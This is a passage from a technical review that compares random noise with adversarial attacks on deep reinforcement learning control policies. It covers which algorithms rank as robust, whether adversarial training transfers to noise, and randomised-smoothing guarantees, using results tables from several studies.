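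Some attacks failed. The attack on PPO's critic raised Hopper's mean return from 3,018 to 3,569 and cut its standard deviation from 879 to 40. Under uniform noise, the mean return was 3,122. The return under attack is 2.7 standard errors above the return under noise, which makes this a clearer case than those from 2021. The false observations seem to have steadied the robot, perhaps by making it move more cautiously.

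To study the tuning problem, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained policies with six methods meant to make them robust and attacked them with 432 configurations of a director-and-actor adversary. For each method, they identified the 5% of configurations that did the most damage. These sets overlapped little, so the settings that work best against one policy are often poor against another.

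Experimenters who tune an attack on one policy and reuse it on others will underestimate the damage to those other policies. In their main tests, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per policy, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The tests took about 8,300 processor-hours for each robot. They also checked whether randomly sampling the attack settings could save effort, using Robust Sarsa with up to 56 configurations. As the number of configurations grew, the sampled attacks came closer to the strongest attack from the full search, but never beat it.

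Their paper does not measure the gap itself, since it has no results for random noise or for ordinary PPO. It does give reason to expect that the attack results from 2021 and 2025 understate the damage, at least for policies that still had a lot of return left. A better-tuned adversary would change little about the conclusion for Ant and HalfCheetah, where PPO already runs backwards, but it could completely change the conclusion for SAC on Hopper, where the loss was 7%.

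### "Random" mostly means uniform

Kos and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2021), and Nakanishi and colleagues all used uniform noise, and none reported a result for Gaussian noise. The software that Andam and colleagues released can apply Gaussian noise, but their published results cover only attacks.

How much would Gaussian noise change? Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a standard deviation of 0.58ε, which gives these equivalents:

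| Robot | ε | Gaussian σ with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 0.043 |
| Ant and HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 0.087 |

If a policy combines many readings, the shape of the noise should hardly matter at equal standard deviation, because a sum of many independent errors is close to normal whatever their distribution. Shape matters more if the policy relies on one or two readings, since a Gaussian error in one of them will occasionally be much larger than ε. Setting σ equal to ε makes the noise 1.73 times as strong as uniform noise between −ε and ε, which would probably narrow the gap between noise and attacks.

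A HalfCheetah test that used truly Gaussian noise provides a rough check. The PPO policy of Gu and colleagues lost 84% of its return at σ = 0.1. At the slightly lower noise level in the table, 0.087, Zhang and colleagues' PPO policy lost 23% and Nakanishi and colleagues' lost 4%. The shape of the distribution is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The policies were different, and if Gu and colleagues added noise to raw readings instead of normalised ones, σ = 0.1 could be a far bigger disturbance for the joint angles. Comparing the noise figure from Gu and colleagues (84%) with the attack figure from Zhang and colleagues (109%) would therefore suggest that noise is nearly as harmful as an attack. In the experiments that measured both on one PPO policy for HalfCheetah, the attack reduced the return by about 5 times as many points as noise did in 2021 and about 25 times as many in 2025.

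## Perturbed actions and the ranking of algorithms

The policy that holds up better under noise may not hold up better under attack. In the observation tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, SAC scored higher than PPO on Walker2d under uniform noise but lower under the strongest attack. An engineer who chooses between them with a noise test, because it takes much less computation than an attack, may therefore pick the one that is weaker under attack. Several broader comparisons of algorithms perturb the actions, either alone or along with the observations.

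### Five algorithms on five robots

Liu, Lee and Sarkar (*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, 2024) trained PPO, its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization), DDPG, TD3 and SAC on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Swimmer. They used six random seeds, with 100 test episodes per seed, and measured the change in return as a percentage of the clean return.

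Their simple perturbations add an error to the observations or actions without using the policy's parameters. The size of the error is random, or a percentage of either the signal or its permitted range. Its direction can follow the sign of each number, oppose it, or be random, chosen once for the whole vector or separately for each number. They tested budgets of 25%, 50%, 100% and 200%, then repeated the tests in steps of 5%.

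Only the versions of the perturbation with a random direction resemble noise. One that opposes the action can halve every torque with a budget of 50% of the action's size, switch the motors off at 100%, and run them in reverse at 200%. Constructing it requires no knowledge of the policy, but it is hardly random. Opposing perturbations generally did the most harm and same-sign ones the least. Because the rankings pool all these versions, a policy that ranks well is not necessarily robust to noise.

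Observation perturbations did most of their damage at small budgets. On HalfCheetah, return fell most between 0% and 10%, and the losses then levelled off. Action perturbations had little effect below 5%, but their effect kept growing, and above 50% they did more harm than observation perturbations. One plausible reason is that once a policy's observations are useless, perturbing them further barely lowers the return, while a larger error in the torque continues to change how the robot moves.

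Ant exaggerates this difference. Averaged over all five robots, the loss from action perturbations grew roughly linearly up to 200%. Without Ant, it grew more slowly, though still faster than the loss from observation perturbations. Ant also reversed the usual pattern. Perturbations that opposed its actions increased the return for most algorithms, and same-sign perturbations were among the most harmful.

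Liu and colleagues suggest that Ant's three-dimensional movement is responsible, or that the policies had not finished learning. The reward may be a simpler explanation. Ant's standard reward subtracts a penalty of half the sum of the squared torques, a coefficient five times HalfCheetah's and 500 times Hopper's. If all eight joints run at half of full torque, the penalty is 1 point per step. Doubling the torques raises it to 4, and halving them lowers it to 0.25. A good policy averages only about 5 or 6 points per step in total. If the simulator calculated the penalty from the perturbed torques, this would help to explain both the reversal and the continued growth.

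### Where the order reversed

SAC and TD3 were the most robust algorithms under the simple perturbations at every budget. DDPG was the most sensitive overall, but TRPO was the most sensitive when Ant was excluded.

The three gradient-based attacks produced a different ranking. FGSM and PGD with 25 steps perturb observations, while the myopic action space attack perturbs actions. It follows the gradient of the policy's value estimate or action probabilities to find a change in the action that should lower the reward. SAC's return fell sharply under this attack even at a small budget, while the other algorithms performed similarly to one another. Under the observation attacks, DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive, although the differences were small when Ant was excluded.

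The two algorithms that did best under simple perturbations therefore each did badly under at least one gradient-based attack. DDPG did badly under both types of perturbation, so part of the ranking stayed the same.

Liu and colleagues suspect that SAC and TD3 benefit from their paired critics and from randomness in training, but they did not test this explanation. SAC's randomness comes from its bonus for varied actions, and TD3's comes from noise added to actions when it computes its learning targets. Training with random errors might help against random errors but not adversarial ones, which would fit the reversal. However, PPO also acts randomly during training and did not do as well.

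The paper also reports that TD3 was the most robust across both families, which seems to contradict its finding that TD3 was among the most sensitive to observation attacks. The likely reason is that the overall score averages the change in return over FGSM, PGD and the action attack, with Ant included. At small budgets, the action attack raised TD3's figure by almost 100%, an effect that disappeared without Ant. A gain that large could hide substantial losses under the other two attacks, and it shouldn't count as robustness because it came from an attack that failed.

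The two families also used different budgets. The simple perturbations were sized as percentages of a signal or its range, while the gradient-based attacks used values from earlier papers. Liu and colleagues warn that the damage from the two families therefore can't be compared directly. The rankings are less affected, because every algorithm faced the same budgets within each family. But the gradient-based attacks may not have been equally strong against every algorithm. PPO and TRPO have no critic that rates individual actions, so the action attack presumably had to use their action probabilities instead. SAC's critic may have guided the attack better.

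SAC's weak point also varies between studies. The benchmark *RoAd-RL* (2026) reports that SAC was particularly vulnerable to PGD, an observation attack, on LunarLander.

The ranking of algorithms can change with the type of disturbance, even when nobody attacks the policy. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) compared PPO and SAC with two algorithms that train against adversaries, RARL and RAP, on the task of centring a cart and its pole. RAP scored highest when white noise affected the force on the cart, though the differences were small. Under a two-step jolt to that force, RAP was the first to fail as the jolt grew. PPO did best under a sustained push, keeping an almost ideal score up to 5 newtons, while SAC failed quickly as the push became stronger.

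### Motor faults that last a whole episode

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, tested random and adversarial faults on the same policies. They focused mainly on offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying actions itself. They tested three offline methods (BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL) alongside PPO, SAC and TD3, which learn by interacting with the simulator.

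Each perturbation multiplies the torque at every joint by a constant:

a′ⱼ = (1 + δⱼ)aⱼ, with every δⱼ between −ε and ε.

The budget ε is 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. At ε = 0.3, each motor delivers between 70% and 130% of the commanded torque. The random version draws each δⱼ from a uniform distribution. The multipliers stay the same throughout an episode, so this version represents a lasting motor fault rather than noise that changes at every step.

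The adversarial version uses differential evolution to search for the worst set of multipliers. It starts with a population of random sets and creates new candidates by adding a scaled difference between two sets to the best one so far, then mixing in values from existing sets. A candidate replaces an existing set if it lowers the return at least as much. The search runs for 30 generations, with 90 sets per generation for HalfCheetah. The attack is black-box because it uses only the returns.

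The table shows the mean returns on HalfCheetah over 1,000 episodes. The offline methods learned from recordings of an expert policy.

| Method | Clean | Random fault | Attack | Loss, random | Loss, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC (offline) | 11,713 | 9,034 | 1,227 | 23% | 90% |
| BCQ (offline) | 11,414 | 8,036 | 244 | 30% | 98% |
| IQL (offline) | 9,316 | 6,198 | 313 | 33% | 97% |
| PPO | 6,822 | 6,579 | 5,985 | 4% | 12% |
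| TD3 | 7,076 | 5,801 | 3,713 | 18% | 48% |
| SAC | 7,664 | 5,610 | 2,841 | 27% | 63% |

An engineer who tested only random faults would choose TD3+BC or BCQ. Under attack, the three offline policies all scored below the other three, and BCQ scored lowest.

On Ant, the offline policies averaged 3,090 points under random faults, compared with 4,183 for the other three. The attack widened the gap, reducing the averages to −1,280 and 1,427. On Hopper, the two groups scored similarly under attack because every policy fell below 500 points.

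Offline policies are fragile because their training keeps them close to the recorded actions. Offline methods impose this constraint because a critic that learns from recordings can badly overestimate actions the recordings don't contain, and the policy cannot discover the mistake by trying them. But if a motor is weak, the robot may need to command a much larger torque than the expert ever did, and nothing in the recordings shows what would happen next.

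Ayabe and colleagues then trained the offline methods on recordings of a less skilled policy ("medium"), and on a mixture of both. On HalfCheetah, the average returns of the three methods were:

| Recordings | Clean | Random fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| Mixture | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 |
| Medium | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |

The order under attack is the exact reverse of the order under random faults. Ayabe and colleagues attribute the benefit of the medium recordings to wider coverage, since those for HalfCheetah and Ant contain a greater variety of situations. Coverage is probably not the whole explanation, because the expert and medium recordings for Hopper were about equally varied, yet the medium ones still raised the average return under attack from 376 to 649. A slower gait may also be harder to destabilize.

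Adding perturbed actions to the recordings did not solve the problem. The experimenters altered the expert's recorded actions but left the rewards and next states unchanged, so the policies learned from actions paired with the wrong outcomes. With adversarial alterations, the average clean return on HalfCheetah dropped to 857.

### Fresh perturbations at every step

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared noise with attacks more closely in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. They perturbed the actions of PPO and TD3 at every step, using the same ε for random noise and attacks, on actions scaled from −1 to 1. One kind of noise was uniform between −ε and ε, and the other was ε with a random sign.

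Their strongest attack trains a new critic for the policy under attack. This critic estimates the return assuming the attack continues at every later step, and the attack chooses the error with the lowest estimated return. The attack is therefore an action-channel counterpart of the worst-case Bellman equation. The table gives mean returns over ten seeds.

| Robot and algorithm | ε | Clean | Uniform noise | Random −ε or ε | Strongest attack |
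|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 0.15 | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | −114 |
| Ant, TD3 | 0.15 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 719 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.2 | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 1,319 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 0.2 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 740 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.2 | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,473 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 0.2 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 621 |

Here the order did carry over. TD3 scored higher than PPO on Ant in every column, and PPO scored higher on Walker2d and Hopper. But the algorithms ranked the same way without perturbation, so the noise test added little information beyond the clean returns.

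For TD3 on Walker2d, Nie and colleagues also varied the budget:

| ε | Uniform noise | Random −ε or ε | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,947 | 3,835 | 2,492 |
| 0.2 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 740 |
| 0.3 | 3,764 | 2,356 | 359 |
| 0.4 | 3,465 | 1,508 | 95 |

The attack did more harm at ε = 0.1 than uniform noise did at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4, the attack removed about eight times as many points as uniform noise did. At ε = 0.2, the ratio was over 100, but only because noise removed so few points (28).

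The two kinds of noise also give very different returns at equal ε. Noise that is always −0.2 or 0.2 has the same root mean square as uniform noise with ε = 0.35. The return under this noise is 3,581, which falls between the uniform results at 0.3 and 0.4, so it seems better to match these two kinds of noise by root mean square than by maximum size.

The gap between adversarial and random damage also depends on whether the perturbation persists. In the motor-fault experiments, the attack removed 2.0 to 4.3 times as many points as the random fault across all 18 combinations of robot and method. With fresh noise at every step, the ratio for PPO and TD3 ranged from 2.5 to over 100. A motor that is 20% too weak stays too weak, so its errors do not cancel out as fresh ones can. The comparison is imperfect because the differential evolution attack also had to keep its perturbation constant, which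 limited the harm it could do.

### Does the order under noise predict the order under attack?

Algorithms do not reliably rank in the same order under random action perturbations as under attack. The motor-fault results are the best test of this because they cover six methods on each of three robots, although the random perturbation there is a lasting fault. A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 if they are identical, through 0 if they are unrelated, to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The table compares the order under random faults with the order under attack, first by return and then by the share of the clean return lost.

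| Robot | Ranked by return | Ranked by share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| HalfCheetah | −0.37 | 0.89 |
| Ant | 0.94 | 0.43 |

With only six methods, a correlation below about 0.89 could plausibly be due to chance, so most of these values are weak evidence. Even so, on HalfCheetah, the policies that earned the most under random faults were not the ones that earned the most under attack, but PPO and TD3 lost the smallest shares of their reward in both cases.

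The return under perturbation is the clean return minus the loss. Mild perturbations cause such small losses that the ranking mostly reflects speed, and the fastest policy usually still comes first. Under a strong attack, the losses are large enough that the ranking mostly reflects fragility. The order changed on HalfCheetah, where the fastest policies were also the most fragile, but not on Ant, where the offline policies were both slower and more fragile.

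The share lost removes the effect of speed, but it isn't a dependable substitute. On Ant, five of the six methods lost between 30% and 35% under random faults. Differences that small are of little use for predicting losses under the attack, where the same five methods lost between 84% and 136%.

Training for one kind of perturbation can change the ranking again. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), trained TD3+BC policies for a million more steps in the simulator with no faults, random faults or adversarial faults. On all three robots, the policy trained further with random faults scored highest under random faults, and the one trained further with adversarial faults scored highest under attack. The HalfCheetah policy with no further training came second of five under random faults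 and last under attack.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a library of 17 robust algorithms under 273 perturbation settings and found that the type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. Anyone who expects an attack therefore needs to test each candidate policy against one.

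## Whether robustness to one kind carries over to the other

Designers often train a policy on perturbed observations in the hope that it will later cope with similar ones. The training can use random noise or attacks, and so can the test, which makes four separate claims:

- training on random noise protects against random noise;
- training on random noise protects against attacks;
- training against attacks protects against random noise;
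- training against one attack protects against others.

A policy's average return under uniform noise cannot be lower than its true worst-case return at the same budget. A high worst-case return therefore guarantees a high average return under that noise, but the reverse does not hold. A policy protected against attacks can still earn less under noise than an unprotected one.

### Trained on noise, tested on noise

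Studies of Gaussian noise gave conflicting results on this question. Training with noise seemed to help on HalfCheetah and highway-env, but it ruined Glossop's cart-pole policies. Rodić did not test the noise-trained PPO under attack on highway-env.

In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017), Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues trained TRPO policies with no perturbations, random perturbations or adversarial ones, then tested them under both random and adversarial perturbations. Their published results cover changes to the robot's true state and physics, but not to its observations. They call these perturbations physically plausible because the robot could actually be in each perturbed state, and because masses and friction stay between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values.

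In one experiment on InvertedPendulum, policies were trained with the state perturbed in at most 10% of steps, then tested at increasing perturbation frequencies. Training with random noise and training with adversarial attacks both helped. The noise-trained policy lost return as random perturbations became more frequent, while the attack-trained policy held up at every frequency, so training on attacks protected better against noise than training on noise did.

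The comparison slightly favours training on the attack, though. Mandlekar and colleagues drew each random perturbation uniformly between −δ and δ, where δ is the perturbation the attack would have used. The random perturbations' root mean square was therefore only 58% of the attack's, so the attack-trained policy may have done better because it was trained on larger perturbations. The random perturbations were also largest in the readings to which the policy was most sensitive, so they depended on the policy. Training was so erratic that the experimenters kept only the best of 15 agents of each type.

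### Trained on noise, tested on attacks

Kos and Song attacked their Pong policy, then trained it further with either uniform noise (β = 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM perturbations (ε = 0.001 or 0.005). They then froze it again and attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. After retraining with enough noise, the policy withstood some of these attacks. They call the results preliminary, show them only in graphs, and suspect that retraining on FGSM works better than retraining on noise.

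FGSM is a weak test of a retrained policy because it can fail when the gradient at the original image is misleading, even if harmful images remain close by. Kos and Song's map of the policy's actions around a single frame suggests that this may have happened, since the regions with the same action were at least as fragmented after retraining on either kind of perturbation as before. They warn that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still succeed.

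In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a different kind of randomness, passing each image through a small convolutional layer whose weights they redrew at every training iteration. This changes colours and textures across the whole screen but leaves the layout intact. One time in ten, the policy received the original image instead. They also penalized the network for representing the original and altered images differently. They wanted to help PPO cope with unfamiliar scenery, but they also ran an FGSM test with ε = 0.01.

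In CoinRun, the policy has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, and the score is the percentage of levels completed. In the DeepMind Lab maze, it collects objects for points.

| Task | PPO, clean | PPO, FGSM | Randomised, clean | Randomised, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, one training level | 100 | 61.5 | 100 | 88.0 |
| CoinRun, 500 training levels | 96.2 | 77.4 | 99.6 | 84.4 |
| DeepMind Lab | 352.5 | 163.5 | 368.0 | 184.0 |

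On the single CoinRun level, randomisation reduced the loss from 38.5% to 12%. In the other two tasks it fell only slightly, from 19.5% to 15.3% and from 53.6% to 50%. The policy also averages its decision over ten random layers at test time, which may make its gradient harder for an attack to follow. If so, part of the improvement comes from the averaging rather than the training.

On the pendulum, training with noise did help against an attack. The policy trained on the attack did better at the frequencies used in its training, but the noise-trained policy did better at frequencies beyond those. However, this attack does not use the reward. It nudges the pendulum towards states where the policy applies more force, on the assumption that large forces lead to instability.

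None of these three experiments used Robust Sarsa or a learned adversary, and weaker attacks can miss a severe weakness, as three of them did with the DDPG policy for InvertedPendulum. There is also a theoretical reason to expect training on noise to give little protection against attacks. The formula that Ford and colleagues tested on image classifiers puts a linear classifier's nearest error 2.33σ away if it errs on 1% of noisy inputs, and 3.09σ away if it errs on 0.1%. Training that removes nine-tenths of the errors under noise would therefore make the smallest successful perturbation only about a third larger.

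### Trained against attacks, tested on noise

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues protected policies with a penalty instead of showing them attacked observations. For each state in training, they look for the permitted false observation that changes the action most, and penalise the policy for the size of that change. With PPO, the penalty is

½ Σₛ max over s′ in B(s) of [μ(s′) − μ(s)]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [μ(s′) − μ(s)],

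where the first Σ is a sum over visited states, μ is the policy's average action and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of its covariance matrix. The MAD attack maximises the same expression. One version of the method searches for the maximum with noisy gradient steps. Another uses a convex relaxation, a simplified model of the network that gives an upper limit on the change. I will call policies from either version "regularised".

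On Hopper, the regularised policy from the convex version had a clean return of 3,704 and an average of 3,709 under uniform noise, but only 1,224 under the strongest attack. If it had been tested only with noise, it would have looked immune to perturbations. The pattern was similar but milder on Walker2d (4,487 clean, 4,475 under noise, 2,076 under attack) and Humanoid (6,401, 6,208 and 4,690).

Noise reduced ordinary PPO's performance by at most 8% in that paper, so the penalty had little to improve. Noise reduced performance more in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, so its results are more informative.

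| Robot | Clean, ordinary | Clean, regularised | Noise, ordinary | Noise, regularised | Learned adversary, ordinary | Learned adversary, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,705 | 2,101 | 2,710 | 636 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,487 | 3,007 | 4,867 | 1,086 | 2,908 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,292 | 5,261 | 4,986 | −872 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 3,632 | 5,486 | 3,619 | −660 | 3,028 |

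The regularised policy lost a smaller share of its return to noise than ordinary PPO did on all four robots. On HalfCheetah it lost less than 1%, compared with 23% for ordinary PPO. But the ordinary policy still earned 1,867 points more under noise, because it ran so much faster without noise. If sensor noise is expected but an attacker is not, the ordinary policy is the better choice for HalfCheetah and the regularised one for Walker2d. On Ant, the difference under noise is small enough to be chance. The Hopper result depends on which paper is used, because the unexplained change in the noise test between 2020 and 2021 raised the loss from zero to 27%.

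The results of Mandlekar and colleagues also mostly favour attack training. Besides the pendulum result, their attack-trained Walker policy kept its clean return under random changes to its physics. The noise-trained policy did too, and the researchers conclude that it is unclear whether attacks add much to random variation of the physics. They suspected that attack-trained policies are robust because they use less force. Mean squared force fell from 1.413 to 0.015 on the pendulum but more than doubled on Hopper, so lower force cannot be the whole explanation.

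Protection against attacks does not always extend to noise outside the attack's budget. In Ford and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the network trained against attacks did worse than an ordinary one under heavy Gaussian noise.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, looked for weaknesses that remain after this kind of training or result from it, comparing ordinary DQN-type policies for Atari games with regularised ones. For three games, Korkmaz computed the smallest change to the image that would switch the policy's action, and split it into spatial frequencies. The changes that fooled regularised policies were more concentrated in low frequencies, which vary gradually across the screen rather than from pixel to pixel, than those that fooled ordinary policies.

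*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* cites this paper and a later one by Korkmaz for the broader claim that adversarially trained policies may stay sensitive to perturbations chosen without reference to the policy. The frequency experiment supports this claim only indirectly, because computing the smallest change requires the policy. A change in lighting, which doesn't depend on the policy, would be a better test. The experiment is also weak evidence about Gaussian noise, which spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies.

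A second experiment comes closer. Korkmaz blacked out each pixel in turn, which requires no knowledge of the policy, and recorded how far the resulting choice of action lowered the estimated return. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy's sensitive pixels lay in a part of the screen that the player cannot reach, while the regularised policy's lay in a column elsewhere. In Pong, the ordinary policy's sensitivity was spread over the equivalent of about 2,480 equally important pixels, and the regularised policy's over the equivalent of four, as measured by the squared ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm. So the training seems to have moved the weak points as well as removing some. But a second map, based on action probabilities, showed no difference between the two kinds of policy by the same measure. Neither experiment measured the loss of return.

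### Trained against one attack, tested on others

The simplest way to train against attacks is to run one during training, so the policy learns from perturbed observations. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO in 2020, using the critic-based attack, and the policies performed badly even on clean observations. On Hopper, the clean return dropped from 3,168 to 174 when they attacked half the training steps, and to 6 when they attacked all of them. On Walker2d, both versions had negative clean returns. The Hopper policy trained with half its steps under attack scored 141 under random noise, which was close to its clean return only because that return was already so low.

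The same approach avoided this collapse in the 2021 paper, with clean returns of 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d. It still gave poor protection, probably because the critic-based attack used in training is weak against PPO. There is no particular reason to expect training against only a weak attack to protect a policy from a strong one.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the policy together with a learned adversary, alternately updating the adversary and the policy while keeping the other fixed. After training, they froze the policy and tested it against Robust Sarsa, MAD, two weaker attacks, uniform noise and newly trained adversaries. The table shows the lowest return across these tests, with the clean return in brackets.

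| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 (3,167) | 1,086 (4,472) | −872 (5,687) | −660 (7,117) |
| Critic-based attack | 291 (2,755) | 733 (4,058) | −672 (3,469) | 447 (5,241) |
| Memory (LSTM) only | 784 (3,060) | 1,259 (2,785) | −513 (5,696) | −886 (5,609) |
| Learned adversary only | 976 (2,559) | 2,213 (3,138) | 33 (4,894) | 2,170 (5,417) |
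| Memory and learned adversary | 1,224 (3,487) | 3,219 (3,920) | 716 (5,612) | 2,485 (5,766) |
| Memory, learned adversary and penalty | 1,772 (3,291) | 3,239 (3,842) | 3,765 (5,359) | 4,806 (6,157) |

Memory alone did not protect the policy, but combining it with a learned adversary helped on every robot, by 248 to 1,006 points. This may be because a policy has to experience manipulation before it can use its memory to recognise it.

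Adding the penalty made a large difference on Ant and HalfCheetah but almost none on Walker2d. The penalty makes the network smoother, which cannot fix weaknesses like the one in the gridworld. Increasing the penalty does not replace the learned adversary either. On Hopper, the strongest penalty tested cut the clean return to 1,436, and no penalty setting matched the policies trained with an adversary.

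Because uniform noise is one of the tests, the table also gives a lower bound on returns under noise. The HalfCheetah policy with all three protections scored at least 4,806 under noise, compared with 5,486 for ordinary PPO. The table does not show which policy scored higher under noise.

The Atari results are similar. In the 2020 paper, a DQN policy for Pong trained with attacks on half its frames scored 10.1 without perturbation and −21, the worst possible score, under PGD. A regularised policy scored a perfect 21 in both tests. Korkmaz later found perturbations within the same limit of 1/255 that changed the actions of regularised policies in three other games, presumably in states without a valid certificate.

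### Noise that guarantees something about attacks

Training a policy with noise does not by itself guarantee any robustness to attacks, but continuing to add the noise at test time can. In randomised smoothing, the policy adds its own Gaussian noise to every observation it receives, including any that an attacker has already altered. Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method that covers a whole episode.

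Take any outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as the pole staying up for 200 steps, and let p be its probability with the added noise but no attack. If the attack's l2 norm, taken over the whole episode, is at most B, the probability under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

The guarantee works because noise hides small shifts. A reading of 0.1 plus noise with σ = 0.2 looks much like a reading of 0.2 plus the same noise, so the policy cannot behave very differently. The worst case is when success depends entirely on whether a single noisy number falls below a threshold. If this happens with probability p, the threshold is σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value, and an attack that raises the number by B reduces the probability of success to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ). Kumar and colleagues show that no attack of size B can reduce it further, even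 one that reacts to earlier noise and actions. They also construct a one-step game in which an attack achieves this bound, so improving the bound requires assumptions about the policy or the environment.

The guarantee holds only if the policy draws fresh noise at every step, after the attacker has chosen that step's perturbation. Because p describes the policy with noise added, the guarantee is useful only if the policy can do its task in that noise. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained with noise too. They then estimated p from 10,000 episodes, so their guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

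Suppose a CartPole policy with σ = 0.2 keeps the pole up for 200 steps in 95% of episodes. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so for B = 0.2 the guaranteed probability is

Φ(1.645 − 0.2/0.2) = Φ(0.645) = 0.74.

No attack of that size can push the success rate below 74%, so the mean return is at least 0.74 × 200 = 148. The guaranteed success rate falls to 36% for B = 0.4 and 9% for B = 0.6. With B = 0.2, the attacker can shift one reading by 0.2 at a single step, or shift all four readings by only 0.007 at each of the 200 steps.

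Most experiments use far larger attacks than that. Shifting all 11 of Hopper's readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps produces a perturbation with an l2 norm of 7.9. At that size, the formula gives essentially no guarantee with σ = 0.2, and a σ large enough to help would obscure the readings with noise.

The guarantees were useful in short tasks. The guaranteed return of the smoothed policy was higher than the measured return of an ordinary policy under attack in CartPole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, but not in a full game of Pong. The formula allows for an early perturbation that ruins every later reward, whereas in Pong a lost point hardly affects the next one. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed policies directly, the policies did much better than guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was too pessimistic or the attack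 too weak.

The *RoAd-RL* benchmark of June 2026 seems to contradict all this. It tested adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to observations as a defence. On LunarLander, the noise lowered the scores of DQN and SAC under every attack, including JSMA, which changes only the most influential readings. Each score is the area under the curve of return against attack budget, from 0 to 0.05, divided by the corresponding area without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss.

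| Policy and attack | No defence | Added noise |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.728 |
| DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.804 |
| DQN, JSMA | 0.920 | 0.813 |
| SAC, FGSM | 0.967 | 0.827 |
| SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.556 |
| SAC, JSMA | 0.802 | 0.663 |

PPO's scores on LunarLander rose, but that policy was so weak that even attacks seemed to improve it. On highway-env, the noise changed no score by more than 0.004.

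The two results are compatible. Kumar and colleagues trained their policies to work in the noise, while the *RoAd-RL* policies were exposed to it only at test time. The noise was also too small to give a strong guarantee against the attacks. For DQN, a shift of 0.01 in all eight LunarLander readings has an l2 norm of 0.028, or 2.8σ. Even if the attacker did this at only one step of the episode, a policy with a 95% success rate would be guaranteed only 12% under the formula. A larger σ would raise that figure only if the policy could still land the spacecraft in the extra noise.

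## How much of the ground existing studies cover

Rodić complains that earlier studies of test-time robustness "usually consider only one type of perturbation or one environment", but neither of the two examples the thesis gives just before this claim supports it.

In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested policies for four MuJoCo robots under uniform noise and five attacks, and introduced a training method that uses a learned adversary. Rodić wrongly describes the noise as Gaussian and says the paper found that training with noise helps, but the new method did not use Gaussian noise. The paper covers both random and adversarial perturbations in several environments, which Rodić says is unusual. Searches for the title of Rodić's other example, a 2021 paper on noise curricula, did not find it, so it can't count for or against that complaint.

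Loose labels make this kind of mistake easy. Zhang and colleagues list uniform noise among their "adversarial attacks", and Gu and colleagues call Gaussian noise an "adversary attack" in a caption.

The first half of the complaint applies to Rodić's own experiments, as Rodić acknowledges in the thesis's conclusion. They cover two environments but only one kind of perturbation. One graph's caption also mentions action delay, but the thesis gives no results for it.

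Gu and colleagues make a similar complaint but mean something different by "type". Rodić's types are noise, attacks and delays, whereas theirs are the parts of the system that a perturbation changes: observations, actions, rewards or the environment. Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper covers more than one of Rodić's types but perturbs only observations. The study by Satheesh and colleagues perturbs observations, actions and the environment, through noisy sensors, faulty actuators and changed physics, but it includes no attacks.

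### Fifteen studies

The table lists fifteen studies that tested trained policies with random perturbations, attacks or both. The study by Gu and colleagues has two rows because they used different robots for the Gaussian noise and the attack.

| Study | Random perturbation | Attacks | What they perturbed | Environments | Algorithms | Sizes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kos and Song (2017) | Uniform, from 0 to β | FGSM | Observations | Pong | A3C | No |
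| Mandlekar and colleagues (2017) | Uniform | Gradient-based | True state, physics | Several MuJoCo tasks | TRPO | Same maximum |
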